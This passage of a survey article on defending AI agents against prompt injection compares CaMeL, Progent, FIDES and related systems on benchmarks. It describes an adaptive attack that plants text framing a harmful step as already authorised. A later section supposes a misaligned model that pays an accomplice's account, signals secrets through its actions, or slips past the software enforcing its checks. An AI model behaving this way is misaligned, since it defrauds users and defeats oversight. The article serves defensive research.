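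Only two of the 1,296 attacks on Randori across three models succeeded. Both were runs of the same case, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file that the attacker had replaced. CaMeL had also failed on this task, which its designers had excluded from the threats they meant to stop. As in the sofa problem, the agent pays the wrong bill because the user told it to pay whatever the file said.

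The policy checks contributed little to the low attack rates. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that a program written for the user's task would never use, so separating the two models should have been enough to stop it. With its policy checks off, CaMeL on GPT-5.2 still resisted all but one of 240 attacks. On this benchmark, the checks reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half and stopped hardly any more attacks. However, AgentDojo's standard attacks don't adapt to the defense. An attacker who knew the design would target the values that the program handles, where the checks do matter.

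### An adaptive test

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* (June 2026) argues that action-checking defences had not faced a test as systematic as Nasr and colleagues' attacks on filters and trained models. Shi and colleagues had tried adaptive attacks on Progent, but nobody had run an independent test across all the main systems. The paper specifies how to run one and begins with Progent.

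The researchers attacked Progent's weakest part, the model that updates the rules. They planted text describing the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the model would add it to the permitted calls. The agent and the rule-updating model both used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The table shows the share of successful attacks, averaged over three runs.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
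|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent remained effective against the adaptive attack, which did somewhat better than the standard one in banking and worse in Slack. The researchers think that making the request sound routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out.

This is weak evidence that such defences resist determined attackers. The researchers tested one hand-written attack on one small model, with only eight user tasks in each setting. They didn't try an attack that stays within the permitted calls, which Progent's designers say it can't stop. Unlike Nasr and colleagues, they also didn't use an algorithm to optimise the attack's text.

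The test revealed a problem with the benchmark. In the workspace setting, every attack failed even against the undefended agent, because the small model kept answering the user's question and did not follow the planted instruction. A defence that did nothing would therefore have received a perfect score if tested only in that setting.

Two other benchmarks suggest where these defences might fail. *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that Progent and a similar system, DRIFT, call a helper model at every step. It warns that its own attack rates are lower bounds, because an attacker could optimise against the exact helper in use. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to agents that write shell commands and found no measurable improvement in security, though it limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. This may be partly because one shell tool can do almost anything, so a rule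 that permits it prevents very little.

### If the model is the adversary

Most of these systems assume that the model starts out honest and that hostile text corrupts it later. FIDES explicitly counts the language model as trusted. In CaMeL, as in other designs where the model writes the plan, a misaligned privileged model can put a harmful step in its program.

Data labels don't reveal whether a model intends harm, because they record where data came from. Suppose a shop's misaligned model writes an accomplice's account number directly into its program. The number didn't come from an email or web page, so it counts as trusted, and a policy that only requires a trusted account lets the payment through. To stop it, the shop needs a policy that specifies which accounts can be paid, such as the card used for the order.

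The guarantees about secrets are more robust. According to Garby and colleagues, even a fully compromised model can write only programs that comply with the checks in the tools, as long as it can't use endorsement. Endorsement would let it get untrusted values past those checks, but wouldn't let it leak a secret. LLMbda's noninterference also prevents the model from spelling out a card number in refund amounts, because the amounts an outsider sees can't depend on a number the outsider isn't allowed to know. FIDES would stop the model from copying the card number into a reply, but a model that had seen the number could still signal it through its choice of actions.

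Progent lets an organisation add fixed rules that apply to every task and that no model can override. These rules work equally well against manipulated and misaligned models. A model also writes rules for each task, but a misaligned model could permit too much, so these rules work as well only if a person reviews the first version.

The simpler rules differ in the same way. Reducing the agent's privileges to those of the customer also limits a misaligned model, as long as the database and payment software enforce the restriction. The Rule of Two offers less protection, because it would let an agent work on a company's production systems without supervision if the agent read only trusted text. That shuts out the outside attacker, but a misaligned model would still have all the access it needs to do harm.

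Any of these protections can fail if the model can get around the software that enforces it. In 1972 James Anderson set three requirements for such software, which he called a reference monitor. Every action a program takes must go through it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. CaMeL's untracked retry loop failed the first requirement, and so did the isolation around OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident. The furniture shop's refund check can meet all three if the payment system accepts requests only through that check, the agent can't edit the code, and the rules fit on a page.
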